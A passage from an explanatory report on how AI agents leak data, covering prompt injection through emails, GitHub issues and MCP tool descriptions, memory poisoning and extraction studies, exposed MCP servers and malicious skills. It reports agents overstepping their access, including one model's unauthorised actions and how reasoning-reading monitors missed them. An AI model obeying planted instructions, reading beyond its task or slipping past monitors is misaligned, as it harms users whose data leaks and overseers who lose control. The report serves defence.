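If a careful employee with the same access would have done the same thing as the agent, the fault is mainly in the configuration, meaning the access and settings that people gave the agent. Otherwise, the model's judgement is at least partly to blame.

In the password case it was both. A careful developer would have looked for the missing file or asked a colleague, and would not have read every variable on the machine. But configuration can largely prevent over-broad reading, and an agent cannot leak a password it cannot read. A code review rarely requires live passwords, so least privilege would keep them out of the agent's reach and rarely hinder the review.

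The agents leaked the screenshots mostly through poor judgement. They needed the images and had to share them with reviewers, but a careful developer would have known that anyone can see a public page. A company can restrict who creates public repositories in its own GitHub organisation, but not in employees' personal accounts, where most of the images were. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Glow recommends configuring agents so that they cannot work unattended, and putting the security team in charge of that setting. This is sensible, but it relies on people reading approval prompts, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

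In the Indian cases, the exposed credentials and excessive permissions were configuration faults on the victims' side, and CERT-In described the weaknesses as ordinary. These weaknesses explain how the agents could get in, but not why agents with other tasks used them. That depends on the models and on how clearly the testers had set the limits.

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet, but it also says that Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail. A separate incident supports the second point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions.

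An agent's poor judgement can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic found in tests that monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which does not see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

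### How leaks supply thieves

GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed credentials, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and verified that 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid. Developers probably pasted many of the secrets into these files themselves, since some quickstart guides tell them to. Setting up an agent can therefore expose credentials before the agent does anything, because connecting it to a service usually requires a credential that the developer has to store somewhere.

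The files that tell an agent how to work on a project can also leak data. Radware's *The New .env* found credentials in some of these files, and in two thirds of the affected repositories, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. Some of these credentials gave direct access to databases. AI-assisted code changes also leak secrets at about twice the rate of changes made by people alone, according to a GitGuardian finding reported in Stocks's *29 Million Secrets Leaked on GitHub Last Year*. This does not show that the AI tools caused the difference, because the people who use them may work faster or have less experience.

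In 2025, an attack called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through software packages. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 infected machines and found 33,185 different secrets on them. The attackers did not need to trick an AI agent to get them. According to Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, later attacks in the same series have also targeted coding agents' sessions, which may still contain credentials the agents have read.

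Removing a leaked file does not cancel the password in it, and someone may already have made a copy. Sonar cites Verizon's 2025 data breach report, which gives a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository. In the Indian cases, agents found the same exposed credential again and reused it in separate operations. Screenshots are harder to find because many scanners search text and cannot read images. A company that finds them can replace a visible password, but it cannot undo the exposure of a customer's billing records.

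## What does persistent memory add to the risk?

An agent without persistent memory loses everything in its context when a session ends, including any planted instruction it has read. A thief therefore needs the planted instruction, the private data and a way to send the data out to be present in the same session. Persistent memory removes that requirement because an instruction saved in one session can affect later ones.

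Persistent memory creates two risks. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false facts or instructions in an agent's stored memory so that they affect later sessions, which can expose information the user has not yet given the agent. In memory extraction, an attacker obtains private facts that the agent stored for good reasons and that the user may have shared months earlier.

### How agent memory works

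The office agent in the roofing example might have a note in memory that the project manager likes short replies. The agent, or a second model running beside it, creates such a note by picking the preference out of a conversation and saving it to a file or database. Saving the note doesn't change the language model itself.

Designs differ in what they store and what they bring back. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, built four common ones into a simulated email assistant:

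| Design | What the software stores | What returns in a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The whole conversation, minus the oldest part once it no longer fits | Everything still stored |
| Searchable history | Past conversation, cut into pieces of 512 characters | The eight pieces most similar to the new message |
| Explicit list | Notes the agent saves, usually when the user asks it to remember something | The whole list |
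| Extracted facts (Mem0) | Short facts that a second model extracts and reconciles with earlier ones | The ten facts most similar to the new message |

To search by similarity, the software turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the new message, then compares the two lists. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

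similarity(x, d) = e(x) · e(d) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(d)‖)

Here x is the new message, d is a stored entry, and e gives the embedding of each. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software adds the highest-scoring entries to the prompt. If the manager asks about a leak over the stairwell, a note about the roofing contractor may score high even if it shares no words with the question.

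The user doesn't choose these entries and usually doesn't see them. The score depends only on what an entry is about, so text from a stranger's email can rank as high as something the manager said.

Services with many users have to keep each user's memories separate. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how three systems do this. ChatGPT and Claude tie every memory to the user's account. Mem0, a widely used memory framework, keeps everyone's entries in the same database but labels each with its user, agent, session and application, and filters searches by label. Someone who asks for another person's memories gets nothing. This isolation controls who can search a memory, but not what gets written into it or where the user's own agent sends the results.

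### Why the delay hinders detection and clean-up

In EchoLeak, Copilot read the planted email and leaked the data while answering a single question. With memory, the leak can come weeks after the agent reads the email. Suppose an agent sorting a user's mailbox reads a stranger's email and stores a memory entry based on it. Three weeks later, the user asks for help with a tax return, the memory search retrieves the entry, and the agent sends the user's income to the attacker. Because no data leaves in the first session and the agent reads no outside text in the second, a check that looks for the lethal trifecta one session at a time could miss the attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which nothing looks wrong either when the entry is stored or when the data is stolen.

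Filters for incoming text can also miss planted memories. They examine what tools return, but a stored memory usually enters a later session alongside the developer's standing instructions. Piet and colleagues point out that because models learn to trust those instructions more than tool results, they can give planted text more authority once it has been stored.

The delay also lets an attacker wait for something worth stealing. In the attack that Piet and colleagues studied, the planted entry does nothing until the user brings up a sensitive subject such as health, money or a legal dispute. The user may then type something more private than anything that was in the mailbox when the email arrived.

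Persistent memory also makes clean-up harder. Deleting the email leaves the memory in place, and some designs store memories in databases that users can't browse. An agent that summarises or merges its memories may also have copied the false content into other entries. To work out what was lost, a company would need to know when the entry was written and which sessions have retrieved it since, and its logs may not go back that far.

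### Poisoned memory in shipped products

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that planted instructions could survive a reset in a mock assistant. OWASP's entry on poisoned memory cites a 2025 demonstration on a real product, in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted false information in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini. Piet and colleagues list demonstrations against both Gemini and ChatGPT, and note that nobody had systematically measured how well such attacks work.

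On 27 October 2025 LayerX, the firm that later found ClaudeBleed, reported a flaw it called Tainted Memories. If someone logged in to ChatGPT opened a malicious page, the page could make their browser send ChatGPT a request that wrote instructions into its memory. ChatGPT accepted the request as the user's own. This type of web flaw has long been known, and the model played no part in storing the text.

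The instructions persisted in the account, so they followed the user to every device and browser, at home and at work, and LayerX gave no time limit for how long they lasted. In its demonstration, a user asked for help with a program and ChatGPT wrote code that fetched further code from an attacker's server. ChatGPT showed a warning, but it was easy to miss. LayerX considered OpenAI's Atlas browser especially exposed because it keeps users logged in to ChatGPT by default and blocked few malicious pages. In a test, Atlas stopped only 6 of 103, while Chrome and Edge stopped about half. LayerX sells browser security, so it had an interest in that comparison. It reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, but its report does not mention a fix.

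Cisco researchers found a way to poison Claude Code's memory and named the attack MemoryTrap. For it to work, the user had to ask Claude Code to set up an untrusted project and then approve installing its packages. Code in a package could then rewrite the agent's memory files for every project on the computer. The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, so the model treated those lines as rules from its user.

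The change lasted across projects, sessions and restarts, and it could switch memory back on if the user had turned it off. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep an access key, it recommended putting the key directly in the source code and gave no warning. A developer who followed that advice and published the project would add to the exposed secrets that GitGuardian counts.

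Anthropic took user memories out of the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, which Cisco says significantly reduces the problem. The change doesn't stop a malicious package from editing the memory files, but Anthropic does not regard that as a flaw in its product. It holds that a program running with the user's permissions is allowed to change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. That is partly fair, since such a program could have copied the user's files without involving Claude. But poisoned memory also gives the attacker a lasting influence on the agent's advice. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler warns that one poisoned memory can also spread to other users, and argues that companies should govern memory as strictly as passwords and identities.

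LayerX and Cisco both showed an agent giving bad advice or writing bad code, which could lead to theft later, but neither demonstrated the theft of a user's data. Outside research, Microsoft counted 50 distinct memory-poisoning attempts from 31 companies over 60 days in early 2026, according to the technology site Automation Switch. The count does not show whether any of these attempts took data.

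### Poisoning an agent by email

Tainted Memories and MemoryTrap both bypassed the model when they wrote to memory. An attacker who knows only the user's email address can also persuade the agent itself to store the attacker's text. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July on several agents, including OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps its memory in text files. The tests used a real mail server with test inboxes, each holding ordinary messages and one from the attacker. The attacker had a single attempt and could not see how the agent reacted.

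Zhang and colleagues tested attack emails written by a model trained for the task. They counted an attack as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of having done so, and acted on it in a new session. With OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, 87.5% of 56 attacks succeeded when the agent checked mail in the background, and 75.0% succeeded when the user had asked it to check. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%. Five simpler kinds of attack, written by hand, never fully succeeded on either model.

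The rates are higher than an attacker should expect because the researchers kept only the 108 of 200 candidate memories that changed the agent's behaviour when placed directly in its memory. They screened the candidates on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the combination that produced the 87.5% result. Most of the harms they tested were things like bad health or financial advice rather than data theft. The models were somewhat better at resisting stored memories that would have weakened the user's security.

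Piet and colleagues did measure theft. Their simulated assistant read a planted email, and in a later session the user discussed finance, health, tax, identity documents or a legal matter. An attack counted as successful if the assistant then emailed the user's details to the attacker. Without defences for the memory, attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% against GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. Planted memory entries could still work after 100 harmless sessions.

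These figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast, because the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions, tools and memory design, and they refined each email against a copy of the assistant. The rates are also rough, because they ran only four test conversations for each combination of topic and memory design.

A false memory does harm only once the agent retrieves it and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, got GPT-5.5 to store fabricated facts about its user in up to 99.8% of cases, a rate that covers storage alone. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents which store and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, so the risk depends partly on how readily the developer makes the agent do both.

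Some earlier results depended on unlikely conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one attack that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent. Chu's survey in April found no benchmark that tested attacks across sessions, but researchers have since published several. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides one with 1,227 hand-checked cases. *MemoryDojo* (November 2026) runs an agent through a series of tasks while its memory builds up, and lets the attacker change only what a tool returns.

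### Getting stored facts out

Account isolation stops one user from reading another's memories. Gao, Chen and colleagues considered a different attacker, the developer of a malicious tool that the victim's agent already uses. Agents often include remembered details in their requests to tools. An agent booking a medical appointment, for example, may pass on the patient's condition. The researchers asked whether a tool could exploit this to collect much of what the agent remembers. Isolation doesn't prevent this attack because the agent acts as a confused deputy, using its legitimate access to its own user's memories on the tool's behalf.

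The researchers tested agents they had built, with three memory designs and three models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model. Each memory held 200 records from public collections of medical or personal conversations. In the main set-up, with GPT-5-mini and medical records, the tool obtained 80.0% of the records when users called on it 200 times, 47.0% with 20 calls and 14.0% with one.

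A single call let the tool obtain 76.5% if it also poisoned the agent's long-term memory with an instruction, because later questions could restart the extraction. However, the simulated user then asked 200 routine questions related to that instruction. When the questions were less closely related, the tool still obtained 42.0%.

The results varied with the contents and design of the memory. The tool obtained 57.5% of the records from personal conversations, but 26.5% when the agent also had a memory design that controls when to search and filters out irrelevant results. In the main set-up, only 61.5% of users' requests received a proper answer during the attack, so many people would probably have noticed that something was wrong, if not what it was. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84.0% of requests received a proper answer.

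Gao and colleagues repeated the attack on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, using Mem0 as the memory. The malicious tool obtained between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records. This is better evidence than the results from home-built agents, because the researchers did not control how the platforms worked. But they still built the test agents, filled the memories with public data and supplied the tool. They did not attack the built-in memory of ChatGPT or Claude, so the study gives no leakage rate for either.

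They also tried two defences against the 80.0% attack. Having a second model screen the tool's responses reduced extraction to 54.0%, and adding a standing instruction not to send out private data reduced it to 32.5%. Both depend on a model judging text correctly. The researchers recommend sorting memories by sensitivity and having software give each tool only the memories it is authorised to receive. This applies least privilege to memory and seems the right approach, but they did not test it.

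### Labels, visible memory and expiry dates

A provenance label records where a memory came from, so software can treat a stranger's text differently from the user's. Piet and colleagues tested a strict form of this labeling. Their software marked any session in which the assistant had read email, and any memory stored during that session. A later session that retrieved a marked memory became marked too, and the assistant could not send anything from a marked session. No attack succeeded under this rule.

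The drawback is serious for an email assistant, because a user who asks it to read a message and reply has to send the reply by hand. David C's stricter rule for Copilot, which lowers the model's privileges when a stranger's text enters the context, has much the same problem.

Piet and colleagues also tested milder rules, which let the assistant store only what the user had typed, barred it from storing anything from sessions in which it had opened the mailbox, or limited each memory to 80 characters. Across all the defences, the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 5% in most set-ups. Each rule loses something useful. An assistant that stores only the user's words, for instance, will not keep a study plan it wrote itself. That rule also could not be enforced where the agent keeps its own list of notes, because the software cannot identify whose words the agent is saving.

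Labels work better than filters because they do not depend on recognising an attack. *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences on nine open-source models. Four of them, including filters on incoming text, did about as badly as no defence. A detector that Zhang and colleagues tried missed about 92% of their emails.

But labelling only outside text would miss a model that its provider has tampered with. In *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered a model to behave safely until its own answers had built up in memory. Its rate of harmful behaviour then rose from under 5% to around 90%.

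Showing users what the agent has stored could also help. When Zhang and colleagues asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, the attack's full success rate on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but its reply usually revealed the attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell less, from 48.2% to 23.2%.

The warning signs appeared in the experiment, but it involved no real users, so it doesn't show whether anyone would act on them. Many people would probably skim the report, given how readily they approve an agent's requests. When the agent checks mail in the background, there may be no report. A list of memories that the user can open and edit is still useful, if only because it makes clean-up possible.

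Expiry dates have the least supporting evidence. A daily.dev summary of expert advice on MemoryTrap recommends clearing memory files regularly, but it cites no test of how much this helps. An expiry date would limit how long a planted entry lasts, though an attacker could plant it again with another email. It would also delete things the user wants kept, such as a note about an allergy. Applying it only to memories from outside sources would avoid much of that loss, but the software would need provenance labels to identify them. The benefit is more certain against extraction, because a tool cannot collect a record the agent no longer has.

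## What does each new connection add to the risk?

The malicious tool in Gao and colleagues' tests could collect an agent's memories only because the agent was connected to it. Anthropic introduced the MCP standard in November 2024. It lets a developer write one connector, or link to an outside service, and use it with any agent that supports MCP. The risk of adding a connector depends heavily on what else the agent is connected to, because the agent can carry text and data from one service to another.

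### How an agent learns what a tool does

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of an MCP connection. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop. The server is a program that offers tools, on the user's computer or elsewhere on the internet. The client is a component inside the host that exchanges messages with servers.

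Suppose the project manager's company connects the office agent to its accounting system. The client first requests a list of the accounting server's tools, with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The host puts this list in the model's context. When the manager asks whether the roofing contractor has been paid, the model matches the question to the description of a tool that finds invoices, and requests that tool. The invoices come back as text, which the host also adds to the context.

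Whoever runs the server therefore writes both the descriptions the model reads before it uses a tool and the results it reads afterwards. The model has to follow a description to some extent to use the tool. The description is also in the context from the start, even if the agent never uses the tool. Third-party skills and the protocols agents use to call other agents rely on descriptions in much the same way.

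### A tool that only had to be present

In April 2025, Invariant Labs, a company that makes security software for agents, demonstrated how an attacker can misuse a tool's description. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to two servers. One was a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that supposedly returned a fact of the day.

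The user saw a harmless description and approved the tool. The server later replaced that description with one containing instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. The agent followed them and sent the user's message history to the attacker through WhatsApp.

The agent never had to call the fact tool, because that tool's description was in the same context as the WhatsApp tool's. Isolating the attacker's code would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because it protects messages in transit but not from an agent with permission to read them. Willison saw this as a confused deputy problem, in which mixing untrusted text with tools that act for the user in effect lets attackers direct those tools.

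The applications in the test, Cursor and Claude Desktop, asked the user to confirm each message before sending it. But the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and only the beginning of the message, so a user could easily have approved the theft. Some applications showed a tool's description at installation but did not tell the user when the description changed.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. The researchers found this version slightly harder to get working. They suspect that models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, partly because of their training. If so, an untrusted server is more dangerous than an untrusted message, although the attacker first has to persuade someone to install the server. The company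 ran both demonstrations on its own set-up and gave no success rates.

More recent tests suggest that the problem was not limited to early products. 凤凰网's *Claude Code被轻易攻破，仅需一个假工具* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, covers a study by researchers in Hong Kong and Shanghai of six coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot. A planted tool's description and replies led the older version of every assistant to run an attacker's code. The attack had mixed results on newer versions. A planted tool could also obtain an assistant's standing instructions, in some cases almost word for word, from models that refuse to reveal them in conversation.

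### The GitHub case

A month after its WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) that an agent could leak private data even when all its tools were trustworthy. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and change a developer's repositories. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers filed one with planted instructions and asked the agent to look through the open issues.

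The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. The leaked information included the test user's salary, their plan to move to South America and details of their private projects.

GitHub's server worked as designed. Invariant Labs calls the vulnerability an architectural problem that GitHub can't fix by patching the server, and expects it to affect any agent that uses the server, whichever model the agent runs on. Claude Desktop asked users to approve each tool call by default, but the researchers point out that many users choose "Always Allow".

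The researchers recommend giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and using software outside the model to limit the agent to one repository per session. That limit would have stopped this leak, but some teams would probably switch it off because it would also block a fairly common request, carrying a correction from one project to another. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules.

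### What changed after the warnings

By August 2025, GitHub's MCP server was scanning tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, to catch them before they leaked (GitHub, 2025). The scan covers what an agent reads and writes, and is free for all users. It blocks one of the most damaging outcomes, but it probably would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary does not look like a credential.

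The protocol has changed mainly in how servers check who is connecting. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first version did not require remote servers to have a login. A revision in March 2025 required web logins to use OAuth 2.1. OAuth, the standard behind "sign in with" buttons, lets a user give a program access to an account without handing over the password. In June 2025 the protocol began requiring servers to check that a login token was meant for them, and in November it changed how client programs identify themselves.

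These rules help keep strangers out of a server. They don't restrict what a server's operator can write in a tool description, and they would not have prevented the GitHub leak, where the agent used its owner's legitimate access.

### Counting the routes

Willison's lethal trifecta offers a simple way to count the routes by which data could leave. Each route needs a connector that reads private data, one that brings in outsiders' text and one that can send data out. One connector can fill more than one of these roles. If an office agent has four connectors of the first kind, three of the second and two of the third, it has

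4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible routes.

Now the company adds a mail connector, which can read private messages, receive mail from strangers and send mail. Each number goes up by one:

5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible routes.

All 36 new routes involve the mail connector, but only one uses it for every step. The other 35 combine it with connectors the company had already approved. For instance, a stranger's email might lead the agent to fetch a contract from the file store and send it out through a chat service.

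| Set-up | Reads private data | Brings in outsiders' text | Can send data out | Possible routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| With the mail connector | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| With a mail connector that cannot send | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Original agent, minus one private source | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Original agent, minus one exit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Original agent, no exits | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

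Removing one of the two exits halves the number of routes, while removing one of the four private sources cuts it by only a quarter. In general, a company eliminates the most routes by removing a connector from the smallest group.

The count measures exposure rather than likelihood, so an agent with 60 routes is not two and a half times as likely to leak data as one with 24. Some routes are hard to use, such as those with an exit that only reaches colleagues. The routes are also not independent, because they all depend on whether the same model follows a planted instruction. Even one route can be enough to leak data. Willison notes that GitHub's server combined all three parts in a single tool, so an agent with no other connector would have had 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 route.

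In the WhatsApp demonstration, an outsider had written the description of the fact-of-the-day tool, so the tool brought in outsiders' text even though it did not appear to. A tool's operator also receives whatever the agent sends in its requests, which is how the tool in Gao and colleagues' study collected memories. A tool from an untrusted author should therefore be counted in both the second and third groups, even if it only reports the weather. Adding one such tool to the original agent would double the count to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48.

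Connectors usually come from different companies, each of which can test only its own. Willison points out that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. The maker of the host application can see every connector in use and could warn about risky combinations, so Willison slightly overstates the problem when he thinks vendors can do nothing to protect users from combinations they assemble themselves. Users still have to do much of the work of protecting themselves.

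### Instructions from a genuine service

Even an established service can send instructions to a customer's agent, as one admitted to doing in December 2026. A company that connects its agents only to established services therefore avoids unknown servers but not this risk.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports on a developer who was making ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. The developer's agent did not use MCP, but the tool served the same purpose as a connector. After about an hour, queries about computing, databases, billing and identity began to fail. Some replies contained a long block of English text written for an AI agent.

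The text called for the computer's login name, its public internet address and the email address on the developer's code changes. It also called for the agent and model in use, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The developer noted that his queries required none of this. According to KIberblick's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026), the text included a threat to reject the request and an offer to let later ones through if the agent cooperated.

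Alibaba Cloud responded on 2 December on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It said frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered a policy against automated abuse. It said the prompt was meant to help distinguish suspicious traffic from ordinary use, and that the company would use the details only for security. In future, it said, it would take such measures only with conclusive evidence of malicious use, and "countermeasure information will no longer be returned as prompts". KIberblick found no security notice and no confirmation that the change was already in place.

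Before the company responded, the developer checked whether someone had tampered with his tool or connection. He repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, a digital proof of a site's identity. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and his Mac had no extra certificate that would have let someone rewrite the traffic. A different program received the same reply, but only if the request included the official tool's exact identifying text.

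The checks and the company's statement both point to Alibaba Cloud's own systems. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could trigger the reply with a single request, though his earlier hour of use may have left some trace that set it off. The checks come from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer provided none of the details and never contacted the address in the text. The Hacker News adds that the company has not said whether it received data from anyone else.

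Other services may be doing the same. KIberblick reports that James Kettle of the security firm PortSwigger published a text with the same error code and demand about 40 minutes before the developer's queries failed. His AI testing tool had received the text from a target in a private bug-bounty programme, where companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two incidents.

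Instructions from an authentic source can still be unsafe to follow. The certificate proved only where the reply came from. A trusted service may request information that its customer would not choose to give, and may also pass on text written by an attacker, as GitHub did. Restricting the agent to its cloud provider's addresses would not have prevented a leak either, because the text contained an instruction to send the data to an address on the provider's own domain, as KIberblick notes.

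KIberblick recommends that the software around the model stop an agent from following instructions in a tool's results unless that is expressly its task. This rule is hard to apply literally to error messages. If a reply says that a query must specify a region, the agent should specify one. A more workable test is whether the user's task requires following the instruction. Listing a company's virtual machines may require a region, but not the user's email address. Least privilege would also help, since a cloud query rarely needs the user's personal settings.

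### How many MCP servers are open to strangers?

In the cases so far, the agent leaked the data. But if an MCP server is on the public internet without a login, a thief can connect to it directly, read its list of tools and use them without having to trick an agent.

Several groups have tried to count such servers. TrendAI's *MCP Security* reports 492 with no client authentication or encryption. SiliconANGLE (December 2025) reported that the firm Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 with no authorisation controls. Four other surveys used different methods: Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, for the security firm Knostic; *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys; the study by Zhou and colleagues; and *Exposed by Design* (2026).

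| Survey | Method | Servers found | Access without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and checked a sample by hand | 1,862 | All 119 in the sample listed their tools |
| Censys | Scanned the internet in April 2026 and read tool lists, but ran no tools | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
| Zhou and colleagues | Searched Shodan and a similar service, then sent a connection request to 28,715 candidates | 7,973 | 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication |
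| *Exposed by Design* | Searched eleven sources in July 2026, such as software registries and certificate logs, then tested 414 servers | About 640 | 380 of the 414 had authentication deficiencies |

These counts do not form a trend. Censys found 12,520 services after four days of scanning and more than 21,000 eight days later, but much of that rise must come from finding servers that already existed. The surveys also measure different things. A server may show its tools to anyone but require a password to run them, so a tool list is weaker evidence of open access than a successful call. *Exposed by Design* measures the absence of OAuth separately from the absence of any credential, so a deficiency it reports does not necessarily mean that a server has no login. The search method can also inflate the percentages, because a server that rejects unauthenticated requests is hard to identify as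 an MCP server.

The figure of 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues is probably the most useful because they tested every candidate, and when two researchers reviewed 100 of the confirmed servers, only one was not a real MCP server. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, so the figure does not mean that two in five servers expose private data. But one was a company's customer database meant for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers reported it to the affected party.

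Servers with more access than they need are harder to count, because a scanner can see which tools a server offers but not which ones its users need. Censys sorted servers by the names of their tools and found 1,056 that offered access to databases, 687 that offered control of a computer system and 642 that stored agents' memories. These counts don't confirm vulnerabilities, and some of the servers may be decoys. Censys thinks one that appeared to publish a company's production passwords was probably fake. Still, roughly 90 servers advertised a tool whose name plainly described running commands, which few people have a good reason to offer to strangers.

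The newer login rules may have been slow to reach these servers. In the Censys scan, 89.4% of services reported the protocol version from March 2025, and only 0.7% reported the version from November 2025. Censys describes the March version as the latest, but two later versions already existed. A server can agree to an older version if the scanner proposes it, so these figures may partly reflect which version Censys proposed.

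A server's login can itself be flawed. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Many of the flaws could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. Of these servers, 81 also connected to an outside service on the user's behalf, so a flaw in the server could expose the user's account on that service. The sample is not representative of all OAuth servers, because the researchers could test only those that register new client programs automatically and had to exclude 316 with strict company access controls. The servers they left out may well include the best-protected ones.

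People are already looking for exposed servers. A diary from the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) examined 14 days of logs from one small web host and found that someone had systematically searched it for MCP servers and AI assistants' configuration files, though it had neither. The searches could have come from thieves, but researchers who count exposed servers leave similar traces.

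## What risks come with third-party skills, models and hosting?

An agent depends on other outside products besides the services it connects to. Suppose the project manager's company adds a skill that a stranger published online for comparing contractors' quotes. The agent's own software comes from a vendor whose build pipeline automatically assembles and publishes each new version. The model may be a free one that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, on construction contracts. A hosting company may run that model on its servers, and a routing service may pick the host. The manager has probably never heard of most of these suppliers.

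Together they form the agent's supply chain. Each supplier can see or change different things:

| Supplier | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Skill author | Whatever the agent can read, if the skill sends it out | The agent's instructions, and code that runs with its permissions |
| Model fine-tuner | Nothing directly, unless the model has been trained to send data out | How the model behaves, including which tools it calls |
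| Build pipeline | The credentials for publishing new versions | The software that every user installs |
| Router or hosting company | Every prompt and every reply | The prompt before the model reads it, and the reply |

Anyone who breaks into a supplier gains the same powers.

### The ClawHub audit

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills used by OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the memory-poisoning tests. According to Snyk (2026), which sells tools for finding security flaws, publishing a skill there in February 2026 required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. ClawHub did not review skills for security before publishing them. Daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February. An installed skill has all of the agent's permissions, which on OpenClaw can include running commands, reading stored passwords and sending messages.

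Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and reported that 1,467 (36.82%) had at least one security flaw and 534 (13.4%) had a critical one. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the technical account by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, gives a clearer description of what counted as a flaw. The scanner combined fixed rules with language models that judged each skill. The researchers also ran it on the 100 most-used skills at another marketplace, skills.sh, and on the ClawHub skills they had confirmed by hand to be malicious.

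| What the scanner flagged | Severity | All of ClawHub | Top 100 on skills.sh | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from suspicious sources | Critical | 10.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Malicious code | Critical | 5.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Hidden or deceptive instructions | Critical | 2.6% | 0% | 91% |
| Careless handling of credentials | High | 7.1% | 5% | 63% |
| Passwords or keys written into the skill | High | 0.7% | 0% | 32% |
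| Reading content from third parties | Medium | 17.7% | 9% | 54% |
| Direct access to money | Medium | 8.7% | 2% | 10% |
| Changes to system services | Medium | 7.6% | 3% | 39.5% |
| Code or instructions fetched while running | Medium | 2.9% | 2% | 21% |

The most common "flaw" was reading third-party content. A skill that looks up the news would count, even if its author had done nothing wrong. Such a skill does add to the risk, because it supplies the untrusted content in Willison's lethal trifecta, but "over a third of skills have a security flaw" sounds worse than that. Of the 1,467 skills, 933 had no critical issue.

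The critical label is stronger evidence, though it still depends on a scanner's judgement. The researchers confirmed 76 skills as malicious, about 1.9% of the total, and consider this an undercount. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, judged 49 likely to be malicious (also about 1.9%). The two audits covered much the same marketplace, so their agreement is better evidence about how people judge these skills than about skills elsewhere.

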